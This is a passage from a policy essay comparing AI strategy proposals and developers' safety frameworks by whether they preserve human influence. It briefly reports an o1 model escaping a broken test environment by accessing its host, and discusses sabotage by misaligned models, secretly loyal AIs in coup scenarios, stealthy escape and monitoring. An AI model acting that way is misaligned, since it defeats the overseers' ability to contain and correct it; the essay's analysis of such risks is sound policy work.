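It is also unclear how mutual the vulnerability is meant to be. *Superintelligence Strategy* denies advocating attacks on other countries' data centres and says it is analysing a situation that may soon exist. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise presents that paper's argument as a forecast that countries will use force to stop rivals from racing. But *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed promoting the idea, urges the United States to threaten retaliation against any rival's destabilising project, and gives maintaining strategic advantage as one purpose of MAIM. An American official could easily read that as a reason to make China's projects vulnerable while protecting America's, which would undermine the stand-off.

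### How the stand-off is supposed to end

Even a stable stand-off would only postpone superintelligence. One criticism of deterrence is that it gives governments no goal beyond prevention. Two countries could monitor each other's data centres for fifty years without getting any closer to agreeing on what to build.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answered critics of MAIM by restating the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and by stressing the need for stabilising measures. Their reply reasonably addresses doubts that a stand-off would form, but it doesn't explain how one should end.

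The original paper briefly describes how the stand-off could end. Hendrycks and colleagues say it shouldn't last for decades. They hope AI will make countries richer, leaders will see more to gain from trade, and relations will improve. Several countries could then negotiate how to share the benefits, jointly supervise a slow version of automated AI research, and eventually develop superintelligence.

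The plan does have an end point, but reaching it depends on friendly relations between countries, which the rest of the plan does little to create. Richer countries might trust each other more, or they might buy more chips and fear each other more. The plan doesn't specify which countries would supervise the research, whether each could veto the next step, or what share of the benefits would go to people in countries without a say in these decisions.

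Hendrycks and colleagues are more precise about acceptable risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest tolerable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar limit for the risk of losing control of AI, but fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times higher than Compton's limit. Nobody can measure the risk from superintelligence to within a few parts in a million, so for now Compton's limit is more useful as an argument for going slowly than as a test that a project could pass.

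### Terrorists, chips and national strength

Terrorists are harder to deter than governments, so the plan tries to limit what they can do. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, even though its members had limited expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could help a similar group make a far worse weapon.

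Their nonproliferation policy treats advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check where the chips were, and the chips might switch themselves off if smuggled abroad. AI companies would protect their model weights and refuse requests for dangerous biological knowledge unless they came from verified customers who need it. Governments would agree to ban releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, because nobody can recall a model once it is public.

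Chinese theft of model weights could ruin Aschenbrenner's plan but leave the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues intact. Aschenbrenner wants security that can withstand China's best spies. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection from well-funded terrorists and from insiders who might leak the weights on principle, but they consider security against a superpower implausible. It could take years, and it would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Their list of possible sabotage measures even includes stealing weights, below open cyberattacks.

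The third goal is competitiveness, which means making chips at home, securing a supply of drones, using AI in the armed forces and keeping society stable during rapid automation. An appendix proposes ways to measure progress toward all three goals.

| Part of the plan | What counts as success | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | No state dares to make a bid for AI dominance | Number of serious, unpatched software flaws that could disable a major AI project |
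| Nonproliferation | Terrorists and other rogue actors can't get or use dangerous AI | Number of advanced chips in unknown locations; attempts needed to break a model's safeguards; time taken to catch a tester abusing the system; whether amateurs can make powerful weapons in a controlled trial; share of computing power spent on improving safeguards; tolerated risk of killing everyone |
| Competitiveness | The state gains power relative to others | Share of advanced chips made at home; share of GDP that comes from AI |

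These are useful to know, but none of them measures how much influence people have. The last one could look excellent in case 4, where AI accounts for a large share of GDP because it does nearly all the work.

### Whether human influence is an aim

The missing measure is surprising because Hendrycks and colleagues describe the loss of human influence, which they call "erosion of control", in some detail. They place the problem under competitiveness and propose two main remedies, better forecasts and fiduciary duties. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, like the one a lawyer owes a client. AI agents would have to be loyal to the people they work for, keep them informed and get their consent for important decisions. They would also have to take reasonable care not to harm the public and could not tell outright lies.

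Other rules would legally tie each AI agent to a person or a human-run organisation. Every agent would carry an identifier linking it to a legal entity, and agents would be expected not to do business with others that had no human oversight. Governments would postpone any decision about rights for AI. The authors suggest a citizens' assembly whose members would debate and vote on what values AI should have.

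These duties would help when an AI deceives its user or serves somebody else, but they would do much less about erosion of control, which can happen even if every AI is loyal. A loyal AI adviser could truthfully tell a firm's owners that they will go bankrupt unless they let it run the company, and the owners could give fully informed consent. If every firm did the same, people would lose control of the economy without anyone breaching a duty. With better forecasts, they might see this coming, but no single firm would have a reason to hold back while its rivals went ahead.

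The paper's proposal on automation is more promising. The paper considers a tax on AI services with rebates for the public, but points out that a government could later stop the payments. It therefore also proposes giving each citizen a cryptographic key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate or rent out their portion, so people could withhold computing power much as workers can go on strike.

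This proposal tries to preserve citizens' bargaining power as well as their income, but it leaves hard problems. One person's refusal would make little difference, so citizens would need to organise something like a union of key-holders. The keys would also have to cover enough computing power for a strike to hurt. And a ruler who controlled the data centres and an automated army might simply change the system so that the keys no longer worked.

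*Superintelligence Strategy* treats human influence mainly as a support for national security. It discusses automation as a matter of political stability, which it considers necessary for competitiveness, and it calls for legal rules for AI that don't weaken the economy. But it argues for compute keys as a way to protect citizens from a concentration of wealth and authority, and one of the questions it sets out to answer is how humans can maintain their status when AI does most work. The paper seems to value human influence for its own sake, but doesn't make it one of the conditions for judging whether the strategy has worked.

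### What each plan allows

Cases 1 and 2 are failures under both plans. Aschenbrenner wants to control superintelligence and keep it away from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues rank everyone's death as the worst foreseeable result of a race and devote a third of their strategy to countering rogue actors.

In case 3, the result depends partly on who the rulers are. Aschenbrenner would regard permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party as a defeat, and rule by a technology executive as a failure of the chain of command. But if an American president gained lasting control through the government project, the United States would still be leading, the AI would be obedient and humanity would not have destroyed itself. He would surely hate this outcome, since he says freedom and democracy are at stake, but his stated conditions rule it out only if "the free world" has to remain free at home.

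Deterrence between countries doesn't rule out case 3 either. Two governments could each use obedient AI to control their own people while still deterring each other. Neither would need a superintelligence that could dominate the other, so neither would necessarily provoke sabotage. Compute keys might make this kind of control harder, but the three main goals could all be met without compute keys.

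Case 4 easily meets Aschenbrenner's conditions, because America has won, the AI does what people ask and elections continue. Whether it counts as success for Hendrycks and colleagues depends on which part of their paper a reader takes as the definition. The case closely matches their description of erosion of control, and it fails their standard that people should have real, not just nominal, authority over AI. It would still satisfy deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness as their appendix measures them.

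The referendum in case 5 also fits Aschenbrenner's conditions, since a democracy made the choice. He doesn't discuss such a vote, but his faith in correcting mistakes would give him a reason to insist that later voters could reverse it. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably object to the referendum, because they want AI to stay under direct human control and want people to approve any severe or escalatory attack. They don't say what should happen if their own citizens' assembly voted to let AI make that decision.

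## No superintelligence until it can be controlled

Aschenbrenner wants America to build superintelligence first, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that several countries will one day build it together. Other groups think nobody knows how to build it safely, so they first require a plan to keep anyone from building it for now. This avoidance condition might expire, and its supporters disagree about when it should.

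### The three phases of *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* has three phases, numbered 0 to 2. The last aims at "transformative AI", meaning AI that could remake the economy but that people still control as a tool. ControlAI distinguishes this from superintelligence.

| Phase | Goal | Conditions | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Safety | Nobody develops superintelligence for 20 years | AIs don't improve other AIs or break out of their environments; developers know in advance what a system can do; general ability stays under a limit | National laws, licences, limits on computing power |
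| 1: Stability | International oversight that survives rivalry between countries | Dangerous AI doesn't spread; countries can check on each other; members gain from cooperating | A monitoring agency, a joint research laboratory, caps on data centres, sanctions |
| 2: Flourishing | Transformative AI under human control | People can measure intelligence and specify what an AI will and won't do | A science of intelligence, safe-by-design engineering |

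ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the conditions in an October 2024 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. An AI that could improve itself or escape would get around every other safeguard, so the plan forbids both. The ban on self-improvement applies to "found systems", which are AIs that developers grow through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. Using GPT-4 to help considerably in developing GPT-5 would break the rule, but using software to transcribe a developers' meeting would not. Miotti acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, so the ban would have to undo an established practice.

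Miotti cites a small example of an escape. In a 2024 test, OpenAI gave its o1 model a broken hacking challenge. The model gained access to the machine that hosted the challenge, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It never left the server, but it got past a barrier its testers had set up.

Before releasing a system, developers would also have to show that it couldn't do certain dangerous things. This is fairly easy for AlphaFold, which only predicts protein structures. It is much harder for a general chatbot, though a developer might manage it for chemical weapons by proving that the training data contained no chemistry.

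The limit on general ability relies mainly on computing power, which is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to what an AI can do. ControlAI therefore wants governments to compare AIs with remote workers on the same tasks. If an AI outperformed the workers, regulators would treat it as if it had crossed the computing threshold.

Miotti calls the 20-year figure a "forcing function" because a definite number made ControlAI check whether its measures would hold that long. He also thinks governments need about 20 years to build new institutions. The figure is a minimum, and some people he knows consider it too short.

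The second phase copies much from nuclear arms control. An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor computing power and check that countries enforced the rules. A cap on each data centre's computing speed would give inspectors a "breakout time", the time a cheat would need to train a forbidden model. Suppose the model needs 10^27 calculations and the cap allows 10^19 per second. Training would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years. If a better algorithm needed a tenth as many calculations, the same data centre could finish in under four months, so the cap would have to fall as algorithms improved.

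Countries that signed up would also share in the work of GUARD, an international laboratory allowed to do more advanced research than private companies. GUARD would pass on whatever it had proved safe. Miotti hopes this would give a country such as Nigeria a reason to join even if it expected to grow faster by ignoring the rules.

### What the third phase offers people

The third phase gets roughly as much coverage as each of the other two. ControlAI's own summary of *A Narrow Path* gives each phase two sentences of between 40 and 50 words. In the Future of Life Institute interview, discussion of the conditions for safety takes about 17 minutes, stability about 25 and the science of intelligence about 20.

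The safety and stability phases come with laws, inspectors and penalties, while the flourishing phase is mostly a research programme. The summary states what the first two phases should achieve if governments carry them out correctly: no superintelligence for 20 years and an oversight system that doesn't collapse. For the third phase, it lists what scientists and engineers should build, and specifies twice that the resulting AI should be under human control. It doesn't mention jobs, wages, elections or who should govern.

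The summary's introduction is more expansive, describing a future without disease or extreme poverty, with almost limitless energy, longer lives and space travel. It adds that this future requires people to control what they create. Human control is a means to prosperity here, and "people" could mean a whole electorate or a handful of officials.

In the interview, the host asked what would happen once AI could automate both mental and physical labour, acknowledging that this might be beyond the plan's scope. Miotti answered that society would have to decide which areas not to hand over to machines. He thinks leaders should still be human, but he left that decision, and how much of politics to automate, to democratic deliberation. He also warned that the technology concentrates power by default, since whoever controls it gains enormous economic and military strength.

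His main remedy for that is GUARD, which he described as a credible commitment to share the benefits. But GUARD shares them among countries, so a government could collect its full share and keep most of it from its citizens, or give them a comfortable income but no say in anything. Miotti acknowledged that how to distribute the wealth remains unsolved, and a plan against extinction can't reasonably be expected to settle it. Still, the plan provides inspectors to detect superintelligence development but no one to check whether voters still run the country.

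### What would end the halt

The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, and it wants a stricter halt. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. People could keep using current AI that is safe. The halt would last, possibly for decades, until development could proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse.

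MIRI's condition for ending the halt is therefore about safety, and the coalition would presumably have to judge when it had been met. That would give the American and Chinese governments great influence over a decision that affects everyone. MIRI does worry that people could be disempowered, but by AI agents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites misbehaviour by existing models as evidence that current training doesn't produce agents people could trust with that much power. MIRI argues for human control on the grounds that people need it to survive.

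MIRI now calls for earlier action than it did in May 2025, when its research agenda aimed to prepare governments to restrict dangerous AI, up to and including a halt, if and when they had the political will. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against merely keeping a shutdown possible for later, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is closer to MIRI's earlier position. It argues especially for "building the brakes" so that humanity can slow down if stronger evidence shows that it must.

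Waiting also carries risks. One disagreement a reader listed in response to *New report*, MIRI's announcement of the agreement, was whether the world could get worse in unforeseen ways over 30 years. A country might suddenly pull out, and by then more countries might be able to build superintelligence, which would make a new deal harder to reach. Someone who fears this might prefer to use AI that is powerful but not superhuman to finish the safety research quickly.

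Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes human control much more central. In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He fears such systems could replace people one job at a time and then supplant companies, nations and civilisation. He therefore wants nobody to build AGI, let alone superintelligence.

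Aguirre would allow "Tool AI", which people can control because it lacks at least one of those properties. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is very capable but can only play Go. Developers could also combine many limited components into a system that was highly general and capable as a whole, provided people could monitor and understand how the parts worked together. Aguirre's standard is that human control must be meaningful and guaranteed. He also calls for new social structures and treats concentration of power as a real concern.

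It is hard to see what technical discovery would end Aguirre's halt. In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, he argues that even if superintelligence were perfectly aligned, human control of it would be either impossible or meaningless, because people would be too slow and too limited to follow what it was doing. He compares people to a chief executive who lives at a slower speed than the company. If the staff worked 50 times faster, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, they would do almost a year's work while the executive was on a week's holiday.

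An alignment breakthrough could eventually satisfy MIRI, but it wouldn't answer this argument, because people would still have to decide whether they were willing to give up control, which is a political choice. ControlAI's position is between the two. Miotti agreed with his interviewer that the halt should last as long as it takes to understand and align these systems, but the third phase of his plan describes a good future that runs on controlled AI and doesn't require superintelligence.

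### Whether case 4 could happen during a halt

A successful halt would prevent a superintelligence from seizing power, but the other cases could happen without one. Miotti accepts that misuse would remain a threat, since a more powerful successor to AlphaFold could help someone design a pathogen. An army of obedient robots could also keep a dictator in power without being highly intelligent. ControlAI and MIRI add restrictions on the spread of dangerous AI, which would help with case 2, but a government that ran the licensing system could still bring about case 3. Case 5 could occur during the halt if voters entrusted nuclear weapons to a weaker AI. Aguirre's standard of guaranteed human control would forbid this, while Miotti would probably advise against it and leave the decision to the voters.

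Case 4 also requires much less than superintelligence, because an employer can replace a worker as soon as AI does the job well enough and is cheaper. An AI that wrote contracts as well as an average lawyer could put most lawyers out of work and still be far below the level these plans prohibit. The most gifted lawyers might keep their jobs, but a country that needs only its most gifted people is already close to case 4.

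Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that, at current rates, AI would automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence, and that work would look completely different within five to ten years. If he is right, the change would come in the first half of ControlAI's 20-year halt.

That forecast is a little hard to reconcile with the remote-worker test, which would bring AI under stricter rules once it outperformed people. But the test is meant to detect general ability, and a company could replace its accountants, designers and sales staff with separate specialised systems, none of which would have to be good at everything. Aguirre's composite systems raise the same difficulty. Each could be under its owner's strict control, and together they could still leave most people with no work that anyone would pay for.

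*Intelligence Curse* argues that automation will move through organisations from the bottom to the top, until capital and control over AI matter far more than people. Powerful institutions would then have less reason to look after the public, and most of humanity could lose its power gradually or suddenly. Much of this could happen before AI reached the level at which a ban on superintelligence would apply.

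A December 2025 post on the dw2 blog concludes that society would need to restrain AI before it reached AGI. It distinguishes losing economic power, when AGI can do almost every job better than people, from losing decision-making power, when superintelligence makes all the key decisions. The distinction is useful but too neat, because people can hand over decisions long before superintelligence exists. A bank might let ordinary software choose who gets a mortgage, and a minister with too much to read might adopt an AI's recommendations.

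How well a halt protects human influence therefore depends on how capable it allows AI to become. ControlAI's proposal would still allow enormous economic change. Aguirre's sets a lower limit and should protect more jobs, particularly those that require a single worker to be independent, versatile and clever. MIRI's might protect the most, even though MIRI argues mainly from survival, because it would stop dangerous advances in capabilities and keep only existing safe AI. But companies can take years to make full use of existing technology, so automation would continue after the research stopped. AI would also keep improving while governments negotiated, so a later agreement would leave more advanced AI in place.

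### What people could do with the extra time

The best reply is that a halt doesn't have to solve this problem if it gives people a chance to solve it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2040* team told Axios that delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and deal with the problems it brings. Aaron Scher, who helped write the MIRI agreement, argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that if America were racing to stay ahead of China, it might have only a couple of months for all the safety work. That is too little time to redesign a tax system, let alone work out what citizens should do when the state no longer needs their labour.

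A halt would also make mistakes easier to correct. If a country let AI run its welfare offices and the results were terrible, officials could switch it off and rehire the staff, provided enough people still knew how to do the job. Officials might not be able to do this once a superintelligence was running everything. Soldiers and civil servants who could refuse an order would probably also stay in place longer during a halt than in a race.

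To enforce a halt, a government would need to license powerful AI and know where the chips are. It might use the same controls to slow automation in particular industries or require that people make certain decisions. ControlAI wants the comparison with remote workers mainly as a warning of superintelligence, but Miotti also thinks policymakers need to know how much of a salesperson's job AI can do to plan society around it. They could also use the same figures to track how quickly people are losing their economic bargaining power.

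This is a good argument for a halt, but it depends on people acting early. If most jobs disappeared in the first ten years, workers would have much less to bargain with in the second ten. They could still vote, but a strike would achieve little. Protections for human influence would be easiest to win at the beginning, when governments still needed workers and taxpayers to make the halt succeed.

The halt would also create powerful institutions. Miotti's interviewer raised the objection that controlling what everyone on Earth may build sounds authoritarian. Miotti replied that the world already forbids people to build nuclear weapons in their back gardens, and that letting dangerous AI spread now would require far more intrusive surveillance later. That is a reasonable defence of having rules, but it doesn't settle who should control GUARD, which would be allowed to do more advanced AI research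 than any private company, or how ordinary people could overrule the governments in charge of it.

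## What developers' roadmaps and frameworks count as success

Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI already work under their companies' safety rules, while Aschenbrenner's government project and ControlAI's treaty remain proposals. The safety rules contain some of the most precise tests of success in this literature. But each company states its aims across many documents, so a danger missing from its safety rules may appear in its policy proposals or annual report.

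### The dated goals in Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic divides its Frontier Safety Roadmap into security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Security covers theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. Safeguards cover dangerous use of the models by customers or people inside the company, and alignment covers harm the models might do on their own. These three areas address cases 1 and 2. In policy, the company tries to get governments to manage the same risks at every other developer.

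In the version of May 2026, Anthropic listed seven goals with deadlines.

| Goal in May 2026 | Deadline | What it would help prevent | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Moonshot" security research | September 30, 2026 | Theft or secret alteration of models by the best-funded attackers | Done |
| Many smaller security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Theft of model weights, tampering with training | Open, now with data-centre and platform security |
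| In-house attacks on the company's own safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Misuse, especially for chemical and biological weapons | Done early |
| Automated investigation of suspicious use | January 1, 2027 | Misuse, starting with cyberattacks | Open |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Harm by the AI itself | Retired, no replacement yet |
| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI checks for trouble | January 1, 2027 | Theft, sabotage and tampering by insiders, human or AI | Open |
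| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | The same dangers at other companies, and democracies falling behind autocracies | Done, two new policy goals |

Six of the seven goals guard against events that investigators could usually date afterwards, such as a theft or an attack. The policy goal is broader, but the document Anthropic counts as meeting it is limited to similar dangers. In that document, the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose incidents. It also calls for investment in "societal resilience", which would make a biological or cyber attack harder to carry out.

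Some of these goals are very easy to check. For its in-house attacks, Anthropic aimed to outdo the combined findings of the hundreds of people it had invited to break its safeguards for a reward. Its automated system was tested on eight questions about biological weapons against each of three generations of defences. In these 24 contests, it beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once. Each result took one or two days, whereas the human contests had taken weeks or months.

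For its alignment goal, Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data for glaring conflicts with Claude's Constitution that Claude itself could detect. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. In October, Anthropic retired the whole goal while it considers a replacement. The result is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if the check didn't depend on Claude, since a misaligned model might overlook a conflict or conceal it. Anthropic still assesses the alignment of its new models, but alignment is now the only one of the four areas without a dated goal.

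The October version added two policy goals. One is a proposal, due on December 15, on how governments can help independent evaluators work inside AI companies. The other is a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due in January 2027, though Anthropic may instead publish an explanation of why it decided against one. Anthropic is working on the framework because automated AI research could outrun governance as well as safety measures. This goal addresses the risk that society won't have time to respond, whereas most of the earlier goals address harm by people or machines. A slower pace would also help with case 4, at least by delaying it.

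### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the roadmap is part of, uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst harm that advanced AI could do. Its examples are threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Case 4 doesn't fit the second example, since it destabilises nothing and might be the most stable society in history. It could arguably fit the first, because some philosophers count a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future as an existential catastrophe.

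In practice, the policy uses four capability thresholds, which are much narrower than the definition. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon of this kind without recruiting one of the few hundred experts worldwide who know how. The third covers misaligned AI that people rely on heavily and that has enough access and skill at deception to commit sabotage, for example by corrupting the training of its successors.

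The fourth threshold is automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its previous rate, probably because of automation. The second test is stricter than it sounds because yearly gains multiply. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power as before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years' progress in one year would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

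This is the closest that Anthropic's safety thresholds come to case 4, because the first of its two tests measures how completely AI can replace people. But Anthropic treats the replacement as a sign that other dangers are near. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that users, even those backed by a powerful state, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, that malicious insiders will not gain much help in causing one, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. A company could meet all these criteria even if it had dismissed all its human researchers.

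Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard alone. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how the policy changed in February 2026. Under earlier versions, Anthropic said it would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, although a footnote let it relax those safeguards if competitors did less. It now commits to a shorter list of measures whatever its rivals do, and recommends the rest to the whole industry. It will still delay a highly capable model until it can make the argument for safety, but only while it has a significant lead.

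Williams and Freund disliked the loss of the pause at first, then decided that candour was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They also report Anthropic's point that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Any threshold has this problem if the company that faces the consequences of crossing it also does the measuring. The new rules reduce the problem by making the consequences milder, which is a real drawback. Anthropic still largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

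OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure. OpenAI doesn't release a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI had early evidence in August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. These rules led it to tighten the security of its research environments and monitor more of what its models write while they reason.

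The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's response to the new laws, counts as a severe harm any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses. OpenAI doesn't release a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, but its account of how it accepts risks gives no maximum probability for such an incident.

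Case 4 contains no incident of this kind. Millions of people might lose their salaries and their say in how their country is run, and the lost wages alone could far exceed a billion dollars. But these losses would result from millions of separate, lawful decisions spread over time.

OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risky system is safe enough. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* borrows the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and treats it as an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings surprises. A good safety case would make cases 1 and 2 less likely, but it wouldn't address what kind of future the transition leads to.

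### Insiders, up to the chief executive

Case 3 gets more attention from Anthropic than the four areas of its roadmap would suggest. At the threshold for automated research, the Responsible Scaling Policy recommends controls or monitoring strong enough to stop anyone inside the company, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around its rules on internal use of its models. In their study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues imagine a company's CEO ordering a secretly loyal generation of AIs. The planned records of AI development would also help, since they are meant partly to show that no insider has manipulated a model's training.

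These are serious measures against one route into case 3, but they have limits. The rule about the chief executive is one of the recommendations to the whole industry, so Anthropic doesn't commit to it unconditionally. Its plan for itself is to keep the records and have AI search them for worrying behaviour. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, receive the assessment, but it needs their approval only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals' models are just as dangerous.

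Employees are another check, because Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, lets staff report breaches anonymously and promises to protect those who do. But the rule about the chief executive takes effect at the threshold where models could replace the entire research staff. If the company did replace them, it would lose many of the people best able to understand a suspicious training run. Outside reviewers could take over some of their role, and the policy requires an outside reviewer when a report on a model this capable has significant redactions.

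The policy offers less protection if a head of government joins the plot. A president could buy obedient AI through an ordinary contract and use it for police work that the law allows. Anthropic's recommendations cover catastrophic misuse by users backed by a powerful state, so they would cover this case only if the end of democracy in one country counts as a catastrophe, which the definition leaves unclear.

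### Control over an AI system and influence over a society

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). When its staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After public release, OpenAI guards against both misuse and misalignment.

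OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists "loss of control" over an AI system as a risk. The term refers to people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also covers a model that acts on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the top tier of this risk, a model surpasses the most expert humans at most complex projects and is so stealthy that nobody monitoring it could rule out that it was escaping control.

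None of this happens in case 4, where every company can direct, modify and shut down its AI, and no AI steals anything. But people have lost influence over the combined result of using all these systems, much as drivers in a traffic jam control their own cars but not the traffic. A bank could switch off the model that decides on loans, but if it did so alone, it would lose business to other banks.

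People can also lose control over a system while keeping their influence over society. If a model escaped to a rented server, that would be a loss of control by OpenAI's definition, and possibly a very dangerous one, but it wouldn't immediately reduce the power of voters and workers. The two are connected over time, because people who can't switch off any of the systems their society runs on are unlikely to have much say in it. The companies are right to work on shutdown first, but a working off switch wouldn't prove that people are still in charge.

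OpenAI's category of harmful manipulation comes closer to human influence. It covers the strategic distortion of people's behaviour, including election interference and campaigns that undermine democracy. OpenAI left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, and probably included manipulation in this framework because this one has to satisfy the European Union's code of practice. The category is the least developed of the four and has no capability tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its own Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

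A working test for manipulation would protect people's ability to make up their own minds, which is one important part of human influence. It would not detect case 4, because the AI adviser in that case can be completely honest. If people follow its advice because the advice is good, nobody has distorted their judgment.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is unusually clear about what technical safety work leaves out. It sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single person or system is at fault. Case 4 fits this description. The paper sets these risks aside because they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily provide. This division of labour is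 sensible as long as somebody else works on the structural risks.

### Anthropic's five pillars

Anthropic acknowledges in its Responsible Scaling Policy that catastrophic risks are not the only ones that matter, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Its first Risk Report under the new policy likewise covers only a small number of catastrophic risks. Anthropic's societal impacts researchers measure how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, and their findings can lead to changes in Claude. They might well notice some signs of case 4. But none of the four thresholds depends on their results, so evidence that people had stopped making their own decisions wouldn't trigger any of the policy's safeguards.

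Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* describes five "pillars" of success, at least three of which are outcome conditions. This is strong evidence that Anthropic defines success as more than the absence of disasters, though a reader of the safety rules alone would conclude otherwise.

| Pillar | What would be true | Would case 4 fail it? |
|---|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | People can develop and use powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | Only if lost influence counts as a severe harm |
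| AI safety is a universal practice | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, and regulators enforce them | No |
| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public better and promote peace | Probably not |
| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | Unprecedented growth "empowers every person to pursue a good life" | Depends on the meaning of "empowers" |
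| AI's benefits are shared by everyone | The benefits reach people everywhere, and the opportunities are spread widely | Probably not |

Case 3 would fail the third pillar, because a country permanently ruled by a president and a few executives isn't a democracy. The pillars are therefore a much better definition of success than a list of thefts and attacks.

Case 4 is harder to judge by Anthropic's pillars. The third pillar calls for democracies to serve the public, which a government can do well without taking instructions from citizens. If "strengthens democracy" means that citizens' votes have more effect on what the government does, case 4 fails, but Anthropic's one-sentence explanation doesn't specify that meaning. The fourth pillar is similarly ambiguous, because people in case 4 are free, comfortable and able to spend their days as they like, but have almost no power over anything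 beyond their private lives.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promises "concrete proof of our progress" in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Her examples are mostly of useful work. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to write a situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. Security teams using Claude have found more than 33,000 serious flaws in common software. These are real benefits, and case 4 would have far more of them.

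The foreword also draws on a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, many of whom hoped AI would give them more time for life outside work. One respondent, a worker in Colombia, was pleased to have cooked with their mother instead of finishing tasks. In Case 4, people would have all the free time they hoped for. A survey of free time or contentment could therefore show its best results ever in a country where nobody's vote made any difference.

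Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* pairs the Advanced AI Framework with proposals for preparing workers and sharing AI's financial benefits broadly. Anthropic calls the two sets of proposals two sides of the same challenge, but it credits only the framework with meeting its roadmap goal.

The other project, described in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), is a fund. Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to it if stockholders approve, and the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. After the first 50% rise, the fund could hold 7% of the shares, worth 2.1 times as much as the original 5% at the baseline. Anthropic might give the money to charities or directly to particular groups of people, perhaps including workers who have lost out to AI.

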